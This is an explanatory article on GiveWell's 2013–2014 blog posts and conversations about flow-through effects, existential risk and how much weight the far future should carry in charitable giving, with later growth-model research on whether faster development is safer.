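# GiveWell's posts on flow-through effects and the moral value of the far future (2013–2014)

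## GiveWell Labs and the argument that the far future comes first

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that researches charities and publishes recommendations for donors. In 2013 and 2014 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote a series of blog posts about a question readers kept asking him, which was whether donors should pay to prevent catastrophes or help people who are poor and sick today, if most of the people they could ever help have yet to live. Karnofsky put a lot of weight on flow-through effects, the indirect consequences of helping someone, such as what that person goes on to do for others. Several people who had thought about human extinction for longer than he had disagreed with him in comment threads and recorded conversations. By then a very rich couple had agreed to work with GiveWell on where their fortune should go, so the dispute could affect how a lot of money was spent.

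### GiveWell and its partners in 2013

GiveWell's main product was a short list of charities with strong evidence behind them and room for more funding, meaning the capacity to use additional money well. For most of 2013 the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) headed the list. AMF pays for insecticide-treated bednets, which cost about $5 each according to GiveWell's *Top Charities* (2012). GiveWell's *Our top charities for the 2012 giving season* (2012) ranked AMF first because no other intervention with clear room for more funding had such strong evidence. In November 2013 GiveWell suspended the recommendation. *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status (room-for-more-funding-related)* (2013) explained that AMF had received $10.6 million through GiveWell since late 2011 and had not yet arranged a net distribution large enough to spend most of it.

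GiveWell chose its areas in advance and disqualified charities that fell outside them. It also could not predict how much money a recommendation would bring, so it had to pick charities able to absorb almost any sum. *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) introduced a research arm free of both restrictions. Labs would take about a quarter of GiveWell's research time and consider any project in any field. It would start with at least $1 million, which donors had promised before anyone knew where it would go.

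Its closest partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They hoped to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes. In *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, Karnofsky (2012) announced that the two organisations would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped. They would share a list of priorities, but each would keep control of its own money. Good Ventures would be the first to hear recommendations from Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving.

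By the spring of 2013 Labs had got less far than Karnofsky had hoped. Karnofsky (2013), in *GiveWell Labs Update*, reported work on the incentives of academic researchers, on the history of philanthropy and on drug policy. He had also concluded that the thing to investigate was a whole cause, rather than a single project, and that Labs should look briefly at many causes before going deep on a few. But no trial of bednets can tell a donor how malaria compares with pandemics or with scientific research. For that Karnofsky needed some general views about the world, and he began to publish them that same month. The main posts and conversations were these:

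- Early April 2013: GiveWell's *Deep value judgments and worldview characteristics* set out the beliefs behind its research.
- 15 May 2013: *Flow-through effects* dealt with the indirect benefits of helping people.
- 23 May 2013: GiveWell's *Possible global catastrophic risks* listed the things that might undo human progress.
- July 2013: *Empowerment and catastrophic risk* asked whether faster development makes the world safer.
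- 19 August 2013: Karnofsky discussed flow-through effects on a recorded group call with Carl Shulman, Robert Wiblin, Paul Christiano and Nick Beckstead.
- 16 January 2014: he discussed existential risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI.
- 3 July 2014: Karnofsky (2014), in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, drew his position together.

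### Two beliefs about the world

The April post separates values from beliefs about how the world works. GiveWell valued human lives equally wherever people lived and judged actions by their expected consequences. Its staff had no agreed view on whether creating a new life is good, or on whether a life that would otherwise never begin should count like a life saved. Karnofsky did not think this had made much difference to GiveWell's recommendations so far. He also told a commenter that future lives are not intrinsically worth less than present ones, though good done today may be worth more because it compounds.

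He thought his disagreements with people who shared his values stemmed from two beliefs. One was that impressive claims deserve scepticism. When someone said that a donation could do enormous good, he doubted it even before finding a flaw, because in his experience most such claims shrank under scrutiny, especially the largest ones. Statisticians would call this a sceptical prior, meaning a belief, held before examining a particular case, that very large effects are rare. Someone who holds it will often prefer a charity he understands well to one that seems far better but that he knows less about.

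Karnofsky also believed that economic development and general human empowerment do good on balance, often in ways nobody planned. By general human empowerment he meant broad gains in people's wealth, health, knowledge and options. If he was right, a donor does not have to choose between improving lives now and improving them later. This belief had much less research behind it than bednets did. When a reader asked for literature on whether broad development or direct aid does more for the poorest, Karnofsky said he had found none that was very informative.

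### Catastrophe and extinction

Karnofsky wrote that the most worrying objection to his optimism was that the same progress that makes people richer may also make disasters bigger. He used "global catastrophic risk" to mean a risk of worldwide damage large enough to halt, reverse or greatly slow the rise in living standards. GiveWell's May list has seven entries, including pandemics, climate change, more destructive weapons, an oppressive government and a failure to keep innovating. He thought it quite unlikely that any of them would kill everyone within the next century or so, partly because many people live in remote places and governments probably maintain refuges.

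The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as a threat of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. A thought experiment from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows how this differs from a global catastrophe. A nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity is a global catastrophe on any definition, but it is not an existential one if the survivors rebuild. A war that kills everyone is both. Parfit guessed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the 99% war and the 100% war. He thought the second difference was much greater, because only a war without survivors would deprive humanity of the billion years or so for which the Earth will remain habitable.

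Karnofsky's post switched between the two ideas, and a commenter, Pablo Stafforini, asked him to keep them separate. The request was fair, because the best-known argument for putting catastrophes first applies only to those from which humanity never recovers.

### Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

That argument comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He addressed it to utilitarians, who judge an action by the total well-being it produces. The argument goes roughly as follows.

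1. A civilisation with very advanced technology could settle the nearby universe. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each supported 10^10 people, 10^23 people could live at once.
2. Their lives would be worth living, and a happy life counts for as much there and then as here and now.
3. Every second of delay in settling the supercluster therefore costs about a hundred trillion potential lives. (With hundred-year lives the division gives nearer thirty trillion, but nothing hangs on that.) If minds can run on computers, the figure rises to about 10^29 a second.
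4. Still, delay costs only a sliver of the total. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do now is likely to shift the date of settlement by more than years or decades. Extinction would cost all of it.
5. Cutting existential risk by a single percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion.

So a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed, and Bostrom reduces utilitarianism to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" He thinks utilitarians who care only about people who exist regardless of what we do should accept a modified version. The "astronomical waste" of the paper's title is the value lost through delay, but later writers mostly use the phrase for the value lost through extinction, according to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry.

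The argument estimates how much is at stake but not how much it would cost to lower the risk. A donor who accepts every step still does not know whether any available project lowers the risk by one part in a hundred or one part in a trillion.

### Beckstead's dissertation

Nick Beckstead reached a similar conclusion from weaker moral assumptions. In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed him about his doctoral work. By then, Beckstead had spent a summer as a research analyst at GiveWell and had recently joined the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford. Beckstead (2013) argues in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* that what matters most for the world, in expectation, is doing what is best for the general course of the next millions, billions and trillions of years. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) later named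 both Bostrom and Beckstead as precedents for their argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*.

Beckstead's argument rests on two factual claims, that humanity may last an extremely long time and that something people can do now would change how that time goes. He adds four moral assumptions. A period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one (Additionality). How much a period adds does not depend on how other periods go (Period Independence) or on when it comes (Temporal Impartiality). An uncertain prospect is worth its expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability (Risk Neutrality). If all of this is true, the value of history is roughly the sum of the value of each century, so a good future that lasts twice as long is worth about twice as much.

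Beckstead gives humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving another billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of spreading to other stars and lasting 100 trillion years. Multiplying these minimums gives 10 billion expected years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would thus add 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. Making the present century go twice as well worldwide would add one century's worth of value, so the cut in risk would be worth 100 times as much, leaving indirect effects aside.

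Nearly all of this comes from the stars. Without them, a 1% chance of a billion years gives 10 million expected years, and a one-in-a-million cut in risk adds only ten. The doubled century then adds ten times as much. Beckstead describes his percentages as reasonable betting odds, and says he deliberately set the odds of a billion years low. They may well be reasonable, but there is no record of past civilisations to check them against.

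Beckstead disagrees with Bostrom about what follows from this result. He calls the broad course of the future (how rich and happy people are, and what technology they have) the world's trajectory, and a lasting change to it a trajectory change. Preventing extinction is the extreme case. But a shift in values or political institutions that made the whole future a thousandth better would also be enormously valuable, and might be much easier to bring about. His examples include the rise of Christianity and the drafting of the US Constitution, which had lasting effects and could easily have gone differently. Edison's invention of the light bulb does not qualify, since someone else would have invented it a little later. Beckstead therefore recommends looking for good trajectory changes in general, and sees no clear reason to focus mostly on extinction.

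Beckstead says his argument doesn't require creating a life to be as good as saving one. Additionality compares a flourishing period with an empty one and doesn't weigh new lives against existing ones. The argument is challenged by person-affecting views, on which "extra" people, those whose existence depends on what we choose, count for less or not at all. If they count for nothing, the argument fails, as Beckstead admits. He replies that reasoning parallel to the main case for that view would imply there is nothing wrong with creating a child who will live in misery. If extra people merely count for less, he thinks that even a weight of 1% leaves the far future very important. On his own minimum figures, however, that weight reduces the 10,000 years to the equivalent of 100, so the one-in-a-million cut in risk only ties with the doubled century. It comes out ahead only if the odds of survival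 are better than his minimum, as he believes they are, or if the cut in risk is larger.

Another way to resist Beckstead's conclusion is to say that good periods matter less once history has contained plenty of them. Beckstead answers that this barely weakens his conclusion if each further period always keeps at least a tenth of its original value. The objection seriously threatens it only if the value of further periods drops close to zero, and does so soon by cosmic standards.

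Beckstead was less certain than his title suggests. Risk Neutrality, combined with unlimited value, implies that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any finite good. He found this unacceptable and had no solution. He also left open whether the best way to shape the future is targeted, like tracking asteroids, or broad, like improving education. In one rough calculation, a year of faster development was worth 100 expected years of civilisation because it slightly lowered the risk of nuclear war, but he acknowledged that someone else might arrive at minus 100. Broad approaches did not automatically favour bednets either. He thought it plausible that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country does substantially more for the far future than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries produce more innovation.

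### Future people and bednets

Donors who had read this literature found GiveWell's list puzzling. Karnofsky wrote in July 2014 that people had often challenged him to explain how anyone could care a great deal about the far future and still give to one of GiveWell's top charities. He had already dramatised the challenge in a heavily edited email exchange with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser from early that year, which includes a mock dialogue between Karnofsky and a composite member of LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. The LessWrong member demands to know how much the far future is worth and how likely humanity is to colonise the stars. Any answer, the member says, will be embarrassing, because it will show that Karnofsky either does not care about future people, puts an implausibly tiny probability on space colonisation, or believes that bednets are the best way to bring it about.

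Karnofsky would not commit to any of the three. He wrote that he valued future people equally with present ones, though he was not sure that creating a person is as good as saving one. He had no idea what probability to assign to space colonization. But he understood the situation in Africa at least somewhat, and he could see a way to do a lot of good there.

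## Flow-through effects and the case for faster development

In GiveWell's May 2013 post *Flow-through effects*, Karnofsky argued that when bednets protect children from malaria, what those children go on to do for others is mostly good and might matter more than the direct benefit.

### The argument of May 2013

Karnofsky's evidence was mostly broad history. Since the Industrial Revolution, life has improved on nearly every measure, and rich countries do better than poor ones on life expectancy, reported happiness, nutrition, civil rights and education. Many past fears about new technology have not come true. American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, rose steeply in the mid-twentieth century and later fell to much lower levels. Karnofsky thought governments and activists often had to fix such problems, but he guessed that wealth and technology made it easier for people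 to organise around causes beyond their own lives.

The proposed mechanism is that as people gain money, information and options, they take on problems they previously lacked the means to work on or had to postpone. Karnofsky's example was GiveWell. Earlier progress had given its staff the security to start something new, the education to do research and the technology to find an audience. It had also dealt with other problems they might otherwise have had to work on.

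Karnofsky concluded that the indirect benefits of a donation might be much larger than the direct ones, which is a reason to distrust precise cost-effectiveness estimates and to favour helping people who are well placed to help others. He also concluded that the most important problem is not always the best one to fund. If problem X matters most but the projects addressing problem Y are much better and have more room for more funding, a donor should consider Y. He thought that even a donor who cared only about women's education might conceivably do best by buying bednets, and that one who cared only about malaria might do best by paying for women's education.

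### Problem X and Problem Y

Beckstead replied the same day, saying the second conclusion did not seem to follow. If solving one problem helps people ten times as much as solving another, he would expect its indirect benefits to be ten times as large too, so the ranking would stay the same. Karnofsky answered with an example in which a donor has a 10% chance of solving Problem X, which would save 1,000 lives, and a 0.1% chance of solving Problem Y, which would save a million. Each person saved has a 1% chance of trying to solve whichever problem remains, with about the same odds of success as the donor.

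On direct effects alone Y wins by 1,000 expected lives to 100. Karnofsky said that indirect effects reverse this and make X better by a factor of about ten. He did not show his working, and the following reconstruction from his figures gives a different answer:

- **Working on X** saves 100 expected lives directly. If X is solved, about ten of the 1,000 survivors try to solve Y, and together they have about a 1% chance. That is worth 10,000 expected lives, but only in the 10% of cases where the donor succeeded in the first place, so it adds 1,000. The total is 1,100.
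- **Working on Y** saves 1,000 expected lives directly. If Y is solved, about 10,000 survivors try to solve X and almost certainly manage it. That saves 1,000 lives in 0.1% of cases, which adds one. The total is 1,001.

So the two are nearly equal. Karnofsky's tenfold advantage appears only if the donor is certain to solve X, in which case the comparison is 11,000 to 1,001. A weaker version of his point still holds, since indirect effects do cancel out a tenfold disadvantage. But the result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If only one survivor in a thousand tries to solve the other problem, the figure for X falls to 200 and Y is much better. If the survivors are ten times as good at solving Y as the donor, X is better by nearly ten to one.

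Beckstead objected to the example's setup, not its arithmetic. The million people saved by solving Y have only one problem left to work on and could solve it a thousand times over, so nearly all of their capacity goes unused. In reality, they would have many other problems to work on. If there were a thousand more like X, the indirect benefit of working on Y would rise from one expected life to about 1,000, and Y would be ahead again.

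His alternative was to keep the size of the problem in the calculation and add a term for how much indirect good comes with each unit of direct good. He called this the flow-through ratio:

promise of a cause = tractability × room for more funding × problem size × flow-through ratio × other factors

A cause can then move up the list because the people it helps are unusually able to help others, though problem size counts as much as before. Beckstead also doubted that the bednet example had much practical use. He thought bednets were unlikely to do more about publication bias than a random handful of existing proposals from people worried about it, and he felt the same about asteroid tracking and disease surveillance. He found Karnofsky's claim more plausible the broader the goal was.

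Karnofsky conceded that his model applied only where success is all or nothing and would change the world enormously, and said he hadn't realized this when he posted it. Beckstead came to think that such cases were important. They ended up nearly agreeing on the more modest claim that people who work where they have an advantage probably produce larger indirect benefits.

### How large are the indirect benefits?

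Even if indirect benefits are good, they may be small. The philosopher Toby Ord argued this in a comment on GiveWell's post. He noted that rich countries being better off does not show that wealth made them so, although he believed it was part of the cause. Extra money also does less good the more one has. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, each doubling of income adds the same amount, so even exponential growth brings only linear gains. Ord put world output at $70 trillion a year, and from this he estimated the world's stock of value at about $1,400 trillion. Doubling that stock would fall far short of doubling well-being, so it might take a huge amount of untargeted wealth to do much good. He added that attempts to raise growth in poor countries were the main failure in the history of aid, while attempts to improve health had succeeded massively.

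Karnofsky accepted much of this, including that a dollar given to an effective health charity in a poor country does more good than a dollar added to that country's income per person, and far more than a dollar added to America's. He claimed only that indirect effects complicate such comparisons. He disputed the verdict on growth aid, because countries with more obstacles to growth tend to attract more aid, which makes the record hard to interpret. But he shared Ord's preference for health programmes, because their evidence was better and he thought better health was about as likely to raise incomes as higher incomes were to improve health.

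Carl Shulman, who took part in the August 2013 call, asked what a donor should try to track. *What proxies to use for flow-through effects* (Shulman, 2013) lists candidates that include total output, population, the sum of people's log incomes, education, peace, the quality of institutions and technological progress. The choice matters because a $100 gift adds the same amount to total income whoever receives it, but on a log scale it counts about fifty times as much for someone who earns $1,000 a year as for someone who earns $50,000. Shulman warned that even if these measures now tend to rise together, a donor who raises one may not raise the others. He also thought the net effect of general technological progress was ambiguous, since it makes people richer but also brings dangerous technologies closer.

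Bednets could do badly on one of these measures. In a comment on GiveWell's July 2013 post *Empowerment and catastrophic risk*, Alexander Gabriel pointed out that GiveWell's charities move money from economies that do most of the world's research to economies that do almost none. If spending stimulates further activity nearby, some of the activity lost in the economies the money leaves would have been research. Karnofsky thought this was probably right to some degree and counted it as a drawback, though he considered the effect very indirect.

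In 2018, Shulman estimated on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, that saving a drowning child 10,000 years ago would have led to hundreds of additional lives by today, because one more person in a tiny population made a noticeable difference to the growth of technology. He based this on population history, not on tracing anyone's descendants. The estimate supports Karnofsky's claim that indirect benefits can far exceed direct ones, at least for the distant past, when one person was a much larger share of humanity. Shulman also found that ancient altruists could have done orders of magnitude more for later generations by contributing to innovation than by saving lives, which fits Beckstead's view that the flow-through ratio varies a lot between activities.

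### Is faster development safer?

All of this assumes that general human empowerment does not make catastrophe more likely. Karnofsky addressed that worry in his late May list of risks, considering whether development raises or lowers each one. The table summarizes what GiveWell published.

| Risk | How development may worsen it | How development may reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| More powerful weapons and technology, including AI | Deadlier wars, terrorism and accidents | Better security, less war and terrorism |
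| Natural pandemic | Little effect | Better surveillance and drugs |
| Climate change | Higher emissions | Cleaner energy, more money for cutting emissions |
| Innovation slows or stops | Little effect | Faster progress counters it directly |
| Scarcity of a key resource | Faster consumption | Better extraction, substitutes |
| Asteroid, supervolcano or solar flare | Little effect | Better prediction and protection |
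| Oppressive government | Better tools for war and surveillance | Stronger defences for everyone else |

He weighed these against what he called global upside possibilities, developments that could make the future far better and less vulnerable to catastrophe. His examples were the end of most poverty, much wiser decision-making, greater empathy and the colonisation of space. He valued such a future so highly that he could imagine choosing development over stagnation even if development were as likely to lead to extinction as to that future.

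In July he considered whether the world should develop somewhat faster or slower, taking for granted that it would keep developing. He told Gabriel that people might well be safer if development stopped altogether, but that faster development could still be safer than slower development.

His main reason was that faster development leaves less time between a danger and its remedy. It may let someone design a deadly virus sooner, but it also brings forward the vaccines, wealth and better judgement that would help people cope with one. If the dangerous period lasts 20 years and carries a 1% risk of disaster each year, the total risk is about 18%. If everything happens twice as fast and the yearly risk stays the same, the period lasts ten years and the total risk falls to just under 10%.

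Karnofsky also believed that a large proportion of the danger came from risks that nobody had yet imagined. Nobody can plan for those, but a richer and more capable world should notice them sooner and respond better. He knew of few cases where people already knew clearly what to do and only needed time to do it. The clearest was asteroids, where development plainly helps.

He made an exception for cases where people identify a particular risk before it becomes technically possible and have a promising plan to avert it. Slower development could then be safer while they carry out the plan, but he knew of no compelling example. He also acknowledged that his argument was about development in general, and that some technologies could raise risk on their own. Gabriel had already suggested Bostrom's answer to this, differential technological development, which means speeding up some technologies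 relative to others to lower overall risk.

The argument depends on a future remedy, and a commenter named Alex Richard asked what that would be for dangerous weapons and oppressive governments. He cited the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself, as a sign that nuclear risk had not fallen over the long run. Karnofsky distrusted the Clock because it implied that nuclear danger was the same in 2002 as in 1980, while he believed the risk had dropped significantly. He suggested colonising other planets and major, widespread improvements in intelligence and altruism as remedies. These seem a long way off, and if they never arrive, faster development doesn't shorten the dangerous period.

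### The replies of January 2014

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky thought they were facing exactly the exception Karnofsky had described. In the *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Muehlhauser said he worried that economic growth speeds up work on artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do) more than it speeds up work on making it safe. Many teams can build AI in parallel, so more money and people bring it sooner. He thought safety research was highly serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before, so extra money does little to speed it up.

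Karnofsky compared development to a great wave that was doing a lot of good, and said Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky were worried about one fish that the wave was pushing along. He allowed that they might be right, but he was less confident than they were. He granted that his analysis fails for someone with a specific risk in mind and a specific plan for dealing with it, and he thought this was where they differed. He still favored faster development when considering dangers in general, provided that more people were working on things that reduce danger than on things that create it.

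Yudkowsky did not accept the general case either. As far as he could tell, nobody invests seriously in prevention until something has gone wrong on a large scale, and even then the research takes time. If biotechnology advances slowly, the first home-made virus to escape may be fairly weak. It would cause an outcry, and people would have time to prepare before the next one. With faster progress, the first incident would be worse and the second would follow sooner. Yudkowsky thought this applied to catastrophic risks of every kind.

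This challenges a central assumption of Karnofsky's argument, that the delay between a danger and its remedy shrinks when development speeds up. Some delays do shrink, but others depend on how long it takes to alarm a government, pass a law or train enough researchers. If that takes five years regardless of the pace of technology, doubling the pace means that ten years' worth of new dangers arrive during the wait. Karnofsky said he would think about it. He also pointed out that he and others were already trying to build defences without waiting for a disaster, and that a richer, more peaceful and more secure world would handle an incident better. He expected artificial general intelligence to turn out very well, but Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser did not share that expectation.

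### What growth models add

Two researchers affiliated with Oxford's Global Priorities Institute later worked out conditions under which an argument like Karnofsky's holds. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with the case in which the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. They call this state risk. Write A for the level of technology, δ(A) for the risk per year at that level, and Ȧ for the speed at which technology advances. The total risk that humanity accumulates is then

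X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

and the chance of surviving is e^(−X). Speed is in the denominator, so moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level and accumulating less risk. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of speed changes nothing. Stopping is fatal, because some risk remains every year forever.

To explain why advanced technology might ever become safe, they add a planner who can give up some consumption to increase safety. In their main example, new technology always raises risk if policy stays the same, but a society that holds its consumption steady and spends all further gains on safety can bring risk down. Early on, people are poor and accept the danger. Later they have more to lose and less use for extra consumption, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever in this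 model only if the value of extra consumption falls faster than it would under logarithmic utility. The diminishing returns that Ord raised against Karnofsky therefore make growth safe here if they are steep enough.

With a current risk of 0.1% a year and growth of 2%, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A ten-year leap in all technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. Proportionally, a one-day leap would raise it by about two in a million. That would matter enormously on Beckstead's view of the future, but advancing the whole world's technology by a day is far beyond what any donor could do with bednets.

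The result also requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. In that case, speeding up technology can reduce the chance of survival from a positive probability to zero. Muehlhauser had a very similar fear about AI.

Developing a new technology may also create risk, which *Existential Risk and Growth* calls transition risk. If each new technology carries a fixed danger, introducing it sooner doesn't change the total. The newest version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) is more guarded about speed, and concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, if running experiments faster raises the danger more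 than proportionately, then beyond some speed growth adds more risk than it removes. The newsletter then treats slowing down as a mistake in almost all circumstances, but that follows only if the world is growing more slowly than the safest rate, which the theory cannot show.

Much also depends on the assumption of a single planner who acts for everyone and has no rivals. Real governments, however rich, may develop dangerous weapons because they fear losing a war. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world run by very advanced AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk. In that world, greater wealth does not make people safer, and faster growth raises the yearly chance of extinction.

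Gan (2026) models Karnofsky's exception in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which studies an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, stronger models and safety research. A delay does harm if existing models stay in use and remain dangerous, but it can also allow time to make later models safer. The main scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The risk falls to 8% if the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original development path while continuing that research with any leftover computing power. The plan works only if safety research is productive enough, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of it provides.

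## How much weight the far future should carry

In July 2014, after a year of arguing that ordinary help has large indirect benefits, Karnofsky turned to how much the far future should count when a donor chooses where to give. Karnofsky made three claims in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*:

- **Most of the good a donor does may fall on future generations.** He accepted this. It made him more interested in scientific research and in preventing catastrophes. Without it he would probably have preferred helping the world's poor, and he would have cared much more about animal welfare.
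- **Bostrom's astronomical waste argument deserves only limited weight.** He saw no obvious flaw in it, but it relies on specific predictions about a distant future, and he could find little behind them except speculation.
- **Accepting Bostrom's argument in full would not show that catastrophe prevention comes first.** A donor who did so might still have good reason to buy bednets.

He still called reducing global catastrophic risk a promising area for philanthropy, because philanthropists can work towards benefits that are widely shared and slow to arrive, and few of them were paying attention to these risks. He only denied that anyone knew enough in 2014 to call it the most important cause.

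Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "existential risk." Karnofsky had taken it to mean something that kills everyone more or less at once. Bostrom's definition also covers permanent stagnation, so "Minimize existential risk!" could include anything that keeps progress going. In the January 2014 conversation that Muehlhauser and colleagues recorded, Yudkowsky reread "Astronomical Waste" and found nothing incorrect in it, but he wished Bostrom had added that charities explicitly devoted to existential risk are not necessarily the best way to reduce it.

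### Capping the influence of one argument

Karnofsky had explained his method three weeks before the July post, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means building a single model of the world, making a best guess at each step and accepting the conclusion. Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several perspectives, noting which option looks best from each, and limiting the weight of uncertain perspectives.

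His example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does basic research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each, then discounts the estimates. They halve the vaccine charity's estimate because its evidence may be overstated, then halve it again because the charity may be badly run, which leaves a quarter. They cut the space charity's estimate by 95% for speculation, then by 75% for possible bad management, 80% because experts favour the vaccine charity, and 95% because charities of that kind have a better record, which leaves one part in 8,000. The space charity still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, which it easily could be if it counts trillions of future lives. A cluster thinker counts the space estimate as one point in that charity's favour and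 weighs it against the other considerations.

The weight a perspective can carry depends on its robustness, which Karnofsky described as something like the odds that his view would stay the same if he had more information, more perspectives and more intelligence. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty therefore gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. A highly certain argument can still decide the matter.

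Karnofsky gave several reasons for the cap. One missing or badly estimated step can ruin a long calculation, and good forecasters tend to combine several models and distrust the outlier. He also imagined a drunk man whose reasoning tells him that jumping from a height has a high expected value. The man could discount the result because he is drunk, but he would still be drunk when deciding how much to discount it. Even so, Karnofsky thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas and leaves its assumptions open to criticism, though he didn't want it to determine the final choice.

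Robert Wiblin objected to cluster thinking with a thought experiment. A donor who believes that the solar system is all there is gives a space charity top marks for potential impact but ranks it second overall. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10^22 times larger, but the ranking stays the same because the charity already had top marks. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often, but that it fails in the cases that matter most. Karnofsky replied that an ideal reasoner could easily leave the ranking unchanged. That seems wrong if the donor was mainly unsure about the size of the universe, but right if the donor mainly doubted that the charity could affect space colonisation at all, since a bigger universe doesn't remove that doubt.

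Beckstead tested a mathematical version of the method that Karnofsky had published alongside the post. It weights each model's estimate by 1/u², where u is the model's uncertainty. Suppose one model values an action at 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and another values it at 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The combined estimate is

(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) / (1/10² + 1/100²) ≈ 1,089

Beckstead thought the higher estimate should dominate. Karnofsky defended the result, 1,089, because the lower estimate was much more confident. But if the uncertainties are standard deviations, 1,089 is about nine standard deviations from the lower estimate and 89 from the higher one, so it is practically impossible under either model. Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, gave the better diagnosis that when two confident models disagree this much, one of them is badly wrong. Karnofsky said he had meant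 the formula to illustrate his thinking, not to make decisions, so the example doesn't refute the informal method.

Karnofsky wanted to decline to put a probability on the far future, but Beckstead argued in *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose Apple shares would be worth buying if there were a 10% chance of a wearable computer that outsold the iPad ten to one. Someone who bets against the shares is then committed to a chance below 10%, even if he thought only about how bad the chief executive is. Beckstead granted that such an investor has not relied on a guess about wearables. As Beckstead recalled, Karnofsky held that he was committed to whatever probability his decision implied.

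A donor who prefers bednets to a far-future project only has to accept an upper limit on the product of the chance of a vast future, its value, and the difference a donation makes to it. Karnofsky could therefore prefer bednets and still think space colonisation quite likely, provided he thought his money would hardly affect it. But the more valuable the future is, the smaller that effect has to be for bednets to remain the better choice.

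Yudkowsky had made a related argument in January. He imagined a lottery ticket that pays its holder $1 and has a one in 100,000 chance of costing someone else $1 million. Each ticket costs the other person $10 on average, yet people who neglect small probabilities will keep buying. Karnofsky answered that he treated robust probabilities differently from shaky ones. That works for lotteries, whose odds are known, but it doesn't settle what to do about the disasters in dispute, whose odds nobody can estimate reliably.

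### Four reasons to help people now

Karnofsky gave four reasons for thinking that a small but dependable improvement to the present might be the best way to improve the far future, even if nobody can trace how it would do so.

He first compared track records. People who took strong opportunities to do something useful produced the steam engine and much economic growth. He knew of few great benefits from people who acted on uncertain arguments about the far future.

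This comparison is probably not fair. In *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (jefftk, 2013), a transcript of the August 2013 call, one speaker reports that Christiano had looked for people who had tried to compare causes by modelling their long-run effects, and had found very few. The speaker thought this might mean that the task is impossible or that it is "virgin ground". With so few attempts, we should expect few successes. Suppose a million people do useful work and one in 10,000 of them changes history, while a hundred people aim at the far future and one of them succeeds. The first group has a hundred successes and the second has one, although each person in the second group was a hundred times as likely to succeed. The steam engine is also an example chosen in hindsight because it succeeded, and it helped start the carbon emissions that GiveWell lists as a catastrophic risk.

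In emails that Karnofsky and colleagues published, Muehlhauser got Karnofsky to state his view more precisely. Karnofsky felt strongly that progress owes more to people who chose well-understood opportunities than to people whose case rested on confusion about probabilities. He was much less sure that it owes more to near-term work than to speculative long-term work in general, and he said that detailed knowledge of a particular risk could outweigh the historical pattern. The pattern is therefore a much weaker argument against donors who have studied a risk closely than against those who have only read an essay about the future.

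Research on old predictions hasn't settled how well people can make long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it difficult to learn much from past forecasts of ten years or more, partly because many were too vague to score. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, judged that the non-fiction predictions of the mid-twentieth-century science-fiction writers were neither very good nor terrible. Dan Luu reviewed well-known futurists' predictions and concluded that their record was quite bad. Even if forecasts were accurate, a donor would still need to know whether people can use them to make the future better.

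Karnofsky's next reason was that society as a whole seems to have prepared for the far future better than any individual mind has. People who pursued tangible goals honestly and creatively did good they couldn't have foreseen, so he concluded that a donor should look for chances to do more good than others with similar goals, in whatever area those chances appear. This is least convincing where future people would suffer most of the harm, since they can't buy anything or vote now, and Karnofsky thought philanthropists were neglecting many catastrophic risks. He also said in the emails that such "markets" for doing good look almost perfectly efficient to people who know little about them but often completely inefficient to the leading expert, so this reason too weakens as a donor learns more.

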